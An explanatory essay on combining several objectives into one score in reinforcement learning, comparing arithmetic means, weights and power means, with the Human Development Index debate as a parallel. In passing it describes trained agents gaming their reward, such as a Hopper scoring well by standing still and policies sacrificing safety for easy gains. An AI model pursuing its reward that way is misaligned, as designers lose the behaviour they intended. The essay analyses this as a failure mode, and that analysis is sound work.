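# Combining several objectives into one score: how averages hide a failing objective, and what power means guarantee

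## Several objectives, one score

Designers of AI systems usually want more than one thing from them. They may want a delivery robot to be quick and safe, or a language model to give correct and harmless answers. They usually score each objective separately and then merge the scores into a single number. The function that merges the scores is called the aggregation rule, and in most cases it is a weighted sum or a plain average. Such a rule lets a high score on one objective make up for a very low score on another, so the merged number can look good while the system fails at something its designers care about. One proposed remedy is to use power means, a family of averages with a setting that controls how heavily low scores count.

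Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback.

### How a robot learns from rewards

A robot carries parcels along a pavement. Its designers want it to arrive quickly, stay upright, save energy and keep clear of people. At each short time step, the robot is in some state (its position, tilt and battery charge, and where pedestrians are) and takes an action (a set of motor commands). The state then changes, partly by chance, since a pedestrian may step left or right. After every step, a program written by the designers computes a reward, a number that measures how well that step went.

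The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions: for each state it assigns a probability to each possible action. Training means adjusting the policy so that the robot collects more reward over a whole run and not just on the next step. To add up a run, researchers use the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full now, counts 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 ten steps later. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. And because chance plays a part in every run, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs that could happen.

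The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the robot is nearing a kerb and a pedestrian is walking towards it. Accelerating may earn more reward on the next step than braking but still have a lower Q-value, because it makes a collision a second later more likely. Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values and shift the policy towards actions with higher ones.

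So far there has been one reward per step. With four objectives, the designers can compute four rewards per step, and the list of them is called a vector reward. The return and each Q-value also become lists, with one entry per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector reward as the one crucial difference between multi-objective and single-objective problems.

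### Why the vectors are not enough

The difference has a large consequence. Single numbers always rank two policies, or declare a tie. Lists of numbers often do neither. Here are three invented policies for the robot, with a score between 0 and 1 on each objective:

| Policy | Arrives quickly | Stays upright | Saves energy | Avoids people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brisk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
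| Careful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Clumsy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Clumsy is easy to reject because Brisk does at least as well on every objective and better on two of them. Researchers call this relation Pareto dominance. Neither Brisk nor Careful dominates the other, since Brisk is faster and Careful is safer around people. A policy that no available policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front.

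Pareto optimality is a weak test. A robot that never leaves the depot will probably pass it, because no robot that moves can match it on energy. Choosing among the policies on the front therefore requires something more. One option is to let a person choose. Hayes and colleagues describe methods that compute a set of policies and leave the choice to the people the result will affect. The other option is an aggregation rule, which the literature on reinforcement learning calls a utility function or scalarisation function. It turns the list of scores into one number, so that any two policies can be ranked or tied.

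Having one score matters even more when training a single policy. A typical algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises its score. If a change raises speed but lowers safety, the algorithm needs a rule for determining whether the policy has improved.

The weighted sum is the simplest such rule. Each objective gets a positive weight, the weights add up to 1, and the combined score is the sum of each score times its weight. Equal weights give the arithmetic mean, which is 0.725 for Brisk and 0.75 for Careful. If the weight on speed is 0.4 and each of the others is 0.2, Brisk wins by 0.76 to 0.70, even though neither robot has changed.

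The weights come mostly from guesswork. Hayes and colleagues describe the common workflow using the example of a water reservoir. Engineers attach a large penalty to floods, a smaller penalty to unmet irrigation demand and a reward to power output. They then train the system, watch what it does, and change the numbers if they dislike the result. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning experts relied on trial and error to design their rewards. This process is slow partly because weights do not translate directly into results, so doubling the weight on power output need not double the power.

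Merging also discards information. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If it learned from one merged reward, its designers could find out only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451. With separate values, they could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. They could then ask whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or the aggregation rule had given that risk too much weight, two faults that need different fixes.

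### Fulfilment

Unlike the scores in the table above, raw rewards usually do not run from 0 to 1. In a standard test problem where a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, the reward at each step is minus the squared angle, minus 0.1 times the squared angular velocity, minus 0.001 times the squared torque. The best possible reward is zero, and a reward of −3 means little to anyone who does not know the formula. The factor 0.001 both converts between units and reflects how much the designer cares about torque, and a reader cannot separate the two.

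El Mabsout and colleagues therefore score each objective by its fulfilment, where 0 means complete failure, 1 means complete success and values in between mean partial success. If the reward for an objective lies between 0 and 1 at every step, its Q-value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) rescales it to between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a Q-value of 7 becomes a fulfilment of 0.7. The designer has to decide what counts as 0.7 on an objective such as "avoids people", and they warn that a poor choice distorts the priorities among the objectives.

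Fulfilment is not a probability, though it looks like one. A robot with a 0.5 probability of delivering on time is punctual on half its trips, while a robot with a punctuality fulfilment of 0.5 might be moderately late on every trip. The two also combine differently. Independent probabilities multiply, and so do degrees of truth in one common version of fuzzy logic, a logic that allows values between true and false. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that combining a score of 0.8 with itself under such a rule gives 0.64. That would be absurd for fulfilment, because a robot does not get slower when its designer lists speed twice. Averaging avoids this problem, since the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8.

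### Reporting and training

People use combined scores for reporting and for training, and the same flaw does different damage in each. In reporting, the score describes a finished system. A misleading score can lead a buyer to choose the wrong robot, but it does not change the robot, and a suspicious buyer can ask for the separate scores. In training, the score shapes the robot's behaviour, because the learning algorithm tries many policies and keeps those that raise the score, even in ways the designers did not anticipate.

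The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a benchmark, illustrates both. Its standard reward at each step is 1, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The robot keeps receiving the constant 1 until it falls, even if it doesn't move. El Mabsout and colleagues note that a robot can total about 1000 either by standing still or by moving forward a good deal but unstably. A reader who sees only the total can't tell which the robot did. The problem was worse when the total was used as a training target, because robots trained without the paper's method of combining objectives frequently reached about 1000 by standing still.

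Their study also keeps the two uses apart. They train the robots on one combined score, built from fulfilments, but compare them with rival algorithms on the benchmark's original reward. This is sensible for a fair comparison, but it means the headline figures do not directly measure the score the robots were trained to raise.

### Can one number express every goal?

There is an older argument about whether separate rewards are necessary at all. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, also claimed that the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising such a reward. It addressed multiple objectives briefly,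 stating that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that it can, but that a linear weighting cannot select some good policies. Suppose only three policies are available, with scores on speed and safety of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Only the third scores above zero on both, and it is Pareto optimal. Yet any weighted average gives it 0.4 and gives the better of the other two at least 0.5, so no choice of weights will select it. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single number, however it is calculated, can represent some preferences, such as a strict priority under which even the smallest gain in safety outranks any gain in speed.

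Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over gambles between histories, and prove that a reward of the required kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
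- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles in equal measure with a third does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a fixed discount factor for that step.

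Strict priority for safety violates continuity. If B is a slow safe trip and C is an unsafe one, we can't accept any chance of C, however small, for a chance of a faster safe trip. So no gamble between the faster trip and C is exactly as good as B.

Goals with a hard limit can violate independence, as in this example adapted from Bowling and colleagues. The robot must deliver as many parcels as possible without letting its expected safety score fall below zero. Plan A delivers 0.5 parcels on average with a safety score of 0. Plan B delivers 1 parcel with a safety score of −1, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Plan C delivers nothing and has a safety score of 1. A half-and-half mixture of A and C delivers 0.25 parcels on average. The same mixture of B and C delivers 0.5, and its safety score is 0, which is allowed. The mixture with B is therefore better than the mixture with A, even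 though A is better than B.

This could count against either such goals or the axioms, and the theorem does not establish which. Many real safety requirements are limits, so it seems hasty to call them irrational. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, although Abel had helped "settle" it a year earlier. There is no obvious replacement, either. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and argued that none is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

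The theorem is of limited practical use to a designer training a robot on four scores. It can establish that a suitable reward exists, but not that this reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The more practical choice is where to merge the scores. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley) distinguishes merging the rewards before the learning system receives them from merging inside the system, after it has learned a separate value for each objective. Both methods produce a single number that determines the action. The second generally takes more computation, but it keeps the separate values, so an aggregation rule can respond to the lowest one and a person can read them all.

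## How an arithmetic mean hides a failing objective

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot add a fifth objective, keeping parcels undamaged, and compare two systems. System A scores 0.95 on speed, balance, energy and parcels, but only 0.05 on avoiding people. System B scores 0.70 on all five. The arithmetic mean is (4 × 0.95 + 0.05)/5 = 0.77 for A and 0.70 for B, so A ranks first even though it fails almost completely at avoiding people.

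A leads B by 0.25 on each of four objectives, for a total of 1.00, and trails by 0.65 on the fifth. The gap between their means depends only on the difference between those two amounts, and A's mean would be the same if it had scored 0.77 on every objective. Compensation means making up for a low score on one objective with high scores on others, and an arithmetic mean allows it however low the failing score is.

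### How low the worst score can be

Someone who knows only the mean can still work out a limit on the worst score. Take n scores between 0 and 1 with mean y, so that they add up to ny. The worst score is lowest when the others are as high as possible. None of them can exceed 1, so together they contribute at most n − 1, and the worst score must supply the rest. No score can be negative either. The guaranteed minimum, the lowest score that any single objective can have given the combined score, is therefore

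max(0, ny − (n − 1)).

This is also the best guarantee available, because for every mean there is a set of scores that reaches it exactly.

For system A the formula gives 3.85 − 4, which is negative, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. The robot could have scored 0 on avoiding people and still reached 0.77, with about 0.96 on each of the other objectives. In general the guarantee disappears once the mean is at or below 1 − 1/n, and that threshold rises with the number of objectives:

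| Number of objectives | A mean at or below this allows a score of 0 | Mean needed to guarantee 0.5 on every objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

If nine of ten objectives get perfect scores and the other fails completely, the mean is still 0.9. Long lists of objectives are common when a judge scores a language model's answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria. On a rubric of twenty equally weighted criteria, a medical answer could score 0.95 while recommending a dangerous dose. With each added criterion, the same mean guarantees less about every other criterion.

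The formula describes the worst case. Many systems with a mean of 0.9 have no score below 0.8, but the mean alone isn't enough to distinguish them from a system that fails one objective completely.

### Changing the weights

The obvious fix is to give avoiding people a larger weight, w, and split the rest equally among the other four objectives. System A then scores 0.95 − 0.9w, while B stays at 0.70 because all five of its scores are 0.70. B overtakes A once w exceeds about 0.28. At w = 0.3, A drops to 0.68 and the ranking looks right.

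But the other four objectives now have a weight of only 0.175 each. Suppose a system C scores 0.95 on everything except parcels, where it scores 0.05 because it crushes most of them. Its overall score is 0.79, up from 0.77 under equal weights, where it tied with A, so the repair has made this failure harder to see. To rank B above every system that fails this badly on one objective, each of the five objectives would need a weight above about 0.28. This is impossible because five such weights would add up to about 1.39, and weights have to add up to 1.

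The guaranteed minimum changes in the same way. A combined score of y guarantees that an objective with weight w scores at least 1 − (1 − y)/w, or 0 if that is negative. At a combined score of 0.9, equal weights guarantee at least 0.5 on each of the five objectives, while the new weights guarantee at least 0.67 on avoiding people and 0.43 on each of the others.

Weights determine how large a gain on one objective must be to offset a loss on another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on speed offsets a loss of 0.1 on avoiding people. With the new weights, the gain must be about 0.17. But a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 on avoiding people still takes the same gain in speed to offset as a fall from 0.15 to 0.05. Most designers would probably want the required gain to rise as the robot becomes more dangerous, and no choice of weights can produce that.

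It is also unclear how to find the right exchange rate. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, argue that nobody can determine a precise conversion rate between objectives that represent different moral values. They conclude that an aggregation rule should discourage very bad results on any objective while still giving some credit for gains elsewhere. That seems sensible under uncertainty, but it still involves exchange rates, because any smooth rule that allows some compensation between objectives implies a rate at every point. The designer can choose whether that rate changes as one score falls.

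### Why training makes it worse

When a mean is the training target, it can create a failure as well as hide one.

Suppose a small change to the robot's policy can raise its speed score by 0.1, while a change of the same size can raise its score for avoiding people by only 0.01, because pedestrians are hard to predict. With equal weights, the change for speed raises the mean ten times as much, so a learning algorithm that follows the steepest improvement will mostly improve speed. The mean gives no extra weight to an objective that is difficult or has fallen behind. As a result, the algorithm will do little to improve how the robot avoids people until the easier gains run out.

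The problem gets worse when the objectives conflict. Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 on both speed and safety, and every 0.1 increase in speed lowers safety by 0.08. Each increase raises the mean, so the algorithm keeps increasing speed until it reaches 1.0. By then safety has fallen to 0.1, while the mean has risen from 0.50 to 0.55. Similarly, the Hopper that learned to stand still gave up movement for a reward that was easier to collect.

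Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues described this problem in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), while designing rewards for a drone. They wrote that adding the rewards together lets some objectives go unsatisfied if others can compensate, so training may produce a policy that ignores the unsatisfied ones.

An experiment in drug design gives some support for this. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit molecules. Each task listed several properties, such as toxicity to the heart or the ability to reach the brain. An edit succeeded only if it improved every property that fell short of its target and kept the rest within a tolerance. One model succeeded on 33.7% of test molecules before reinforcement learning. Training it on an arithmetic mean cut this to 24.2% with one learning algorithm and to 9.5% with another. Success rose to 39.7% when the first algorithm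 used a geometric mean instead, and to 37.3% when the second used a smoothed version of the minimum.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean over-optimised the easy properties and sacrificed others. That is plausible, but it may not be the whole explanation. The runs with an arithmetic mean used scores that were not yet on a common scale, so a property with a wide range could have dominated the sum, and the comparison includes no run that averaged rescaled scores. The edited molecules also drifted much further from the originals. The reward formula had no term for similarity, so at least that part of the damage was not a trade-off between scored objectives.

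### Compromises that no weights select

Trying many sets of weights and keeping the best result does not always avoid these problems, for a geometric reason. Vamplew and colleagues give an example of a good policy that no set of weights selects.

Suppose training can produce only three robots: a reckless one with (speed, safety) scores of (1, 0), a timid one with (0, 1) and a balanced one with (0.45, 0.45). A weighted arithmetic mean never selects the balanced robot, because its score is always 0.45 and one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. Moving the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from timid to reckless. A designer tuning the weights by trial and error would see the behaviour jump and might conclude that no compromise exists.

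Suppose we plot speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. To find the highest sum, we slide this line up and to the right until it reaches the last attainable point. The balanced robot lies slightly below the straight line joining the other two robots, so the sliding line always passes the balanced robot before it reaches the last of the other two. A balanced robot at (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the joining line, and any weight on speed between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

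The attainable set contains all the outcomes that some policy can produce. If this set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, then every Pareto-optimal outcome has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, though it may tie with other outcomes. If the set's upper-right edge has a dent, no weights select the outcomes inside the dent.

Authors use "concave" for opposite shapes of the Pareto front, so it is safer to describe the set than to use that word. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook that treats lower scores as better, states that weighted sums reach only the extremes of a concave front. Gao and colleagues make the same statement about molecules, where higher scores are better. But a curve that is concave in the usual mathematical sense bulges up and to the right, and weighted sums do find compromises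 on that shape when higher is better. Their statement is correct only for a front that bends inwards, which is the shape that *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls a "concave region".

How often dents in the Pareto front matter in practice is harder to establish. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a weighted sum with 11 sets of weights in a small simulated environment and found only extreme solutions. A non-linear rule also missed many solutions there, so the learning method may be part of the cause. In one robot task, *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) found that randomly varying the weights worked about as well as searching for the whole Pareto front. Dents also don't matter if one system is best on every objective, because there is no trade-off to make. *Harmony Harness*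 (2026), which searches for better software to run around a language model, ended its search on one benchmark with a single design that led on both objectives.

Randomising is another way to fill a dent. If the operator tosses a coin each morning to choose between the reckless and the timid robot, the expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), better than the balanced robot's on both objectives. But pedestrians would still face a robot with a safety score of 0 on half the days.

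### When compensation is the right thing

Averaging is still appropriate when the objectives are exchangeable. Suppose the five scores measure the share of parcels the robot delivers on each of five equally busy weekdays, and the customers don't mind which day their parcels arrive. Then a good Thursday makes up for a bad Tuesday. A rule that penalised the robot for its worst day would favour a system that delivers fewer parcels in total but spreads them more evenly across the week.

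Averaging is also right when the scores are noisy measurements of one thing. Suppose five judges rate the same answer, whose true quality is 0.70, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of their ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.045. The lowest of the five ratings averages about 0.58, and adding more judges would lower it further. If one judge misreads the answer and gives it 0.05 while the others give 0.70, the mean falls to 0.57 and the minimum falls to 0.05.

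A rule that protects against a failing objective also gives a faulty measurement more influence. If A's score of 0.05 came from a broken sensor, ranking A first may have been correct. The designer has to know whether a low score is a real failure or a measurement error, because the aggregation rule treats both the same way.

### The Human Development Index

The same argument has arisen outside AI over the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index combines scores for a country's health, education and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and it is now their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

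Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the HDI, defended the index's move away from the arithmetic mean in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. A country in the middle of an HIV epidemic ought to put more emphasis on improving health than it did before the crisis. Under an arithmetic mean, though, an improvement in the health score counts the same however low that score has fallen.

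UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still take an arithmetic mean within education, averaging the schooling that children can expect and the schooling that adults have had. The justification is that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to enrol their children, so it seems right to let one score offset the other. Benin scores 0.578 for its children and 0.213 for its adults, which gives 0.396 for education. The geometric mean of that score, 0.628 for health and 0.550 for income gives an index of 0.515. An arithmetic mean of the three would have given 0.525.

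Even a difference as small as 0.01 can put a country in a different category. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) reports that India entered the "high human development" group for the first time with a score of 0.700, up from 0.699 a year earlier.

The sharpest criticism came from Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's Development Research Group. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep the index unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 for Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 for the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's average income was only 460 times the poorest's.

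The figure is low because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes in the scores. A 1% rise in any of the three raises the index by about a third of 1%. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that its income score was almost zero, and an extra fifty cents raised that score by as large a percentage as an extra year of life raised the health score. Benin is a milder case because its income score is not far below its health score. UNDP's figures imply a value of about $340 for a year of life there, compared with about $390 under an arithmetic mean.

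In a sense the formula worked as intended, since it gives the most importance to whatever lags furthest behind, and in the poorest countries that was income. But as Ravallion pointed out, a poor country's health system could collapse and its index could still rise with a little economic growth. The geometric mean had made the exchange rate between components variable, but gains in one could still offset losses in another, and hardly anyone had checked what the rate became at the extremes.

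Rodríguez replied that such rates follow automatically from caring more about the lagging dimension. He also argued that the index measures people's capabilities, so its rates are not valuations of life. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because if the index's exchange rates are irrelevant, it is hard to see why a constant rate was a defect. He agreed that it was one, and proposed using the economist Satya Chakravarty's index, which also relaxes the constant rate but with less extreme results. He added that the old rate was constant only between scores. The rate between dollars and years of life had always varied, because income enters the index as a logarithm.

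Ravallion seems right that anyone who adopts an aggregation rule should work out how much of one objective it trades for another, especially near zero. It is less clear whether his alternative, Chakravarty's indices, is better. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that those indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly.

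## Power means and how the exponent limits compensation

The old and new versions of the Human Development Index use different averages, but both averages belong to one family. For n scores x₁ to xₙ and a chosen number p, the power mean is

M_p(x) = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p).

A power mean raises every score to an exponent p, takes the ordinary average, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 the scores are unchanged and the result is the arithmetic mean. At p = −1 each score becomes its reciprocal, and the result is the harmonic mean. System A from the previous section, with four scores of 0.95 and a score of 0.05 on avoiding people, has four reciprocals of about 1.05 and one of 20. They average 4.84, and the reciprocal of that is 0.207. The failing objective contributes 20 of a total of about 24, so it largely determines the result.

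The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 from either side, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. This is because x^p is close to 1 + p ln x when p is near 0, so averaging the powers amounts to averaging the logarithms. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score, and as p rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the highest.

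| Exponent p | Name | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +∞ | Maximum | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | | 0.680 | 0.70 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.207 | 0.70 |
| −2 | | 0.111 | 0.70 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two systems tie at about p = 0.59, and every lower exponent ranks B first.

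El Mabsout and colleagues rely on four properties of power means. The mean lies between the lowest and highest scores, so B, with five equal scores, stays at 0.70. Reordering the scores does not change the mean. The mean never falls when a score rises, but it may not rise either. At the strict end, where the mean is the minimum, making A faster leaves it unchanged. The mean also never falls when p rises, so a designer can move from a strict rule to a lenient one by raising p.

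### What a small improvement is worth

To find how much the mean gains when one score rises slightly, raise both sides of the definition to the power p, which gives M_p^p = (1/n) Σ xᵢ^p. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives p M_p^(p−1) · ∂M_p/∂xᵢ = (1/n) p xᵢ^(p−1), and so

∂M_p/∂xᵢ = (1/n) (xᵢ/M_p)^(p−1).

When p is below 1, the power p − 1 is negative, so improving a score below M_p raises M_p by more than 1/n per unit, and improving a score above M_p raises it by less. The gain from improving a bad score, divided by the gain from improving a good one, is (x_good/x_bad)^(1−p), because n and M_p cancel. In system A, the good scores are 19 times the bad one. A small improvement in avoiding people therefore raises M_p as much as the same improvement in speed at p = 1, 19 times as much at p = 0 and 361 times as much at p = −1.

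This changes what a learning algorithm does in the earlier case where speed is ten times as easy to improve as avoiding people. If the speed score is 0.95, the algorithm works on avoiding people until that score reaches about 0.095 under the geometric mean, 0.30 under the harmonic mean, and 0.44 under p = −2. It then switches to speed, which it favours from the start under the arithmetic mean. A lower exponent keeps the algorithm working on a difficult objective for longer, but the score at which it switches still depends on how difficult the objective is.

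Under the geometric mean, the rate of exchange between objectives varies with their scores, which no set of weights in an arithmetic mean can achieve. If a robot has a speed score of 0.70, raising it by about 0.08 offsets a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 on avoiding people. Offsetting a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 would require a speed score of 2.1, which is impossible because the scale stops at 1.

### A ceiling for negative exponents

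If the scale did not stop at 1, a speed of 2.1 would fully compensate for the fall from 0.15 to 0.05 under the geometric mean. Under the harmonic mean, whose exponent is −1, no speed would be high enough. The fall adds 13.3 to the sum of reciprocals, and a speed of 0.70 contributes only 1.43 to that sum, which is the most that a faster robot could remove.

The general limit takes two lines to prove. Let m be the lowest score and let p be negative. The sum of the xᵢ^p includes m^p, and none of its other terms is below zero, so the average of the powers is at least m^p/n. Undoing a negative power reverses the inequality, which gives

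M_p ≤ n^(1/|p|) · m.

With five objectives, the harmonic mean (p = −1) cannot exceed 5 times the worst score, and the power mean at p = −2 cannot exceed 2.24 times the worst score. System A's worst score is 0.05, so its harmonic mean cannot exceed 0.25 and its mean at p = −2 cannot exceed 0.112, however high its other scores are. The multiplier, n^(1/|p|) for n objectives, shrinks towards 1 as p becomes more negative, so the power mean approaches the minimum.

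The ceiling on the mean rises with the number of objectives. If one of 20 objectives scores 0.05 and the rest are perfect, the harmonic mean is still 0.51. To keep the mean within a fixed multiple c of the worst score, |p| has to be at least ln n/ln c. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) starts at this exponent in its search for policies that do well across the whole family of power means. If a policy has to reach 60% of the best attainable mean, c is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the exponent is about −3.2 for five objectives, −5.9 for 20 and −9.0 for 100. The mean at that exponent is close enough to the minimum that the best policy there also reaches 60% of the best attainable mean at every lower exponent.

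El Mabsout and colleagues state as a theorem that for any change in one score, some change in another keeps the power mean the same. For negative exponents, this can fail when a score falls. In the harmonic example above, their formula gives a speed of about −0.08, which is not a possible score. The theorem does hold when a score rises, since a rise always leaves room for some fall in another score, and their proof of a guaranteed minimum needs only this case.

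### A score of exactly zero

When the exponent p is zero or negative, the formula is undefined if any score is exactly zero, because it requires taking the logarithm of zero (p = 0) or dividing by zero (p < 0). The natural fix is to take the limit as that score approaches zero, which makes the whole mean zero. With a positive exponent, one zero score doesn't force the mean to zero. For example, at p = 0.5, four scores of 0.95 and one of zero give a mean of 0.61.

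A designer may want a total failure on any one objective to make the mean zero, but the mean then hides differences on the other objectives. A robot that scores 0 on avoiding people and 1 on everything else ties with a robot that scores 0 on everything. Training can also stall, because if two objectives are at zero, improving only one leaves the mean at zero, and an algorithm that searches for small improvements finds none.

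When a score is just above zero, the sign of the exponent matters again. For exponents from 0 up to but not including 1, the mean's gain per unit of that score grows without limit as the score approaches zero. For a negative exponent, the gain can never exceed n^(1/|p|), which is 5 for the harmonic mean of five scores. The geometric mean is therefore very sensitive to small errors in scores near zero. Suppose a robot scores 0.95 on four objectives and its true score on avoiding people is 0.01. Its geometric mean is 0.38, but if a short test records the 0.01 as 0, the mean drops to 0. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives the geometric mean as an example of this statistical instability and concludes that no general bound exists on how much data such functions need.

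Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping scores away from zero. Kim and colleagues assume that every reward exceeds some positive constant. Replacing zeros with a small number also works, but the choice of number then determines how much a zero lowers the mean. If four scores are perfect and a fifth is zero, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.40, while replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.16.

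### The axioms behind the family

Plenty of formulas penalise low scores. Economists arrived at this one by asking how to compare distributions of income or wellbeing among people, and the argument carries over if objectives take the place of people. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a study of automated decisions, lists the standard requirements (2018) on a welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that ranks such distributions. Restated for objectives, they are:

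- Monotonicity: raising a score, with the rest unchanged, makes the system better.
- Symmetry: swapping the scores of two objectives makes no difference.
- Separability: if two systems have the same score on some objective, the level of that score does not affect which system is better.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: taking a little from a high score and adding it to a lower one, without reversing their order, makes the system better.

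Results by the economists Debreu and Gorman show that a separable, monotonic, symmetric and continuous ranking must agree with a sum f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) for some increasing function f. Scale invariance then limits f to x^p with a positive p, ln x, or −x^p with a negative p. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires f to flatten as scores rise, so that a transfer from a higher score to a lower one increases the sum. This holds for ln x and for the powers with p below 1.

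The axioms so far determine how systems rank but not the value of the score. At p = −1 the sum is −24.2 for system A and −7.1 for system B, which ranks them correctly but is not on a scale from 0 to 1. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) credits Cousins with two further axioms that standardise the values. In effect, doubling every score must double the result, and if every score is 1, the result must be 1. Only power means, weighted or unweighted, satisfy all the axioms. Errors are then in the same units as the scores at every exponent, which Cousins regards as the main practical advantage over the plain sum.

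*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) traces the transfer principle to Pigou in 1912 and Dalton in 1920, and scale invariance to Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on measuring inequality. According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), Atkinson showed that a sum of f(x) terms satisfies the transfer principle if and only if f is increasing and concave. He also asked what equal income for everyone would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. In the family of functions now named after him, the answer is a power mean with p below 1. Similarly, system A's harmonic mean of 0.207 makes it as good, by this standard, as a system scoring 0.207 on every objective.

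Hervé Moulin's work on fair division brought these axioms together, and reinforcement learning took them from there. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite it for monotonicity, symmetry and the family itself, and treat each entry of a vector reward as the wellbeing of one user. (Their printed formula puts the 1/n outside the power, which gives the right value only at p = 1.)

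### How far the axioms reach

Kim and colleagues describe power means as the only class that satisfies key axioms "such as monotonicity, symmetry, and independence of scale". Those three axioms don't single out power means by themselves, because separability is also needed. A rule for three objectives that gives the lowest score a weight of 1/2, the middle one 1/3 and the highest 1/6 meets every axiom in the list above except separability. Under this rule, if two robots both score 0.1 on safety, one that scores 0.42 on both speed and energy beats one that scores 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on energy, by 0.26 to 0.25. If both score 0.9 on safety, the first robot loses by 0.50 to 0.52. The ranking depends on the safety score even though it is the same for both robots, which separability rules out.

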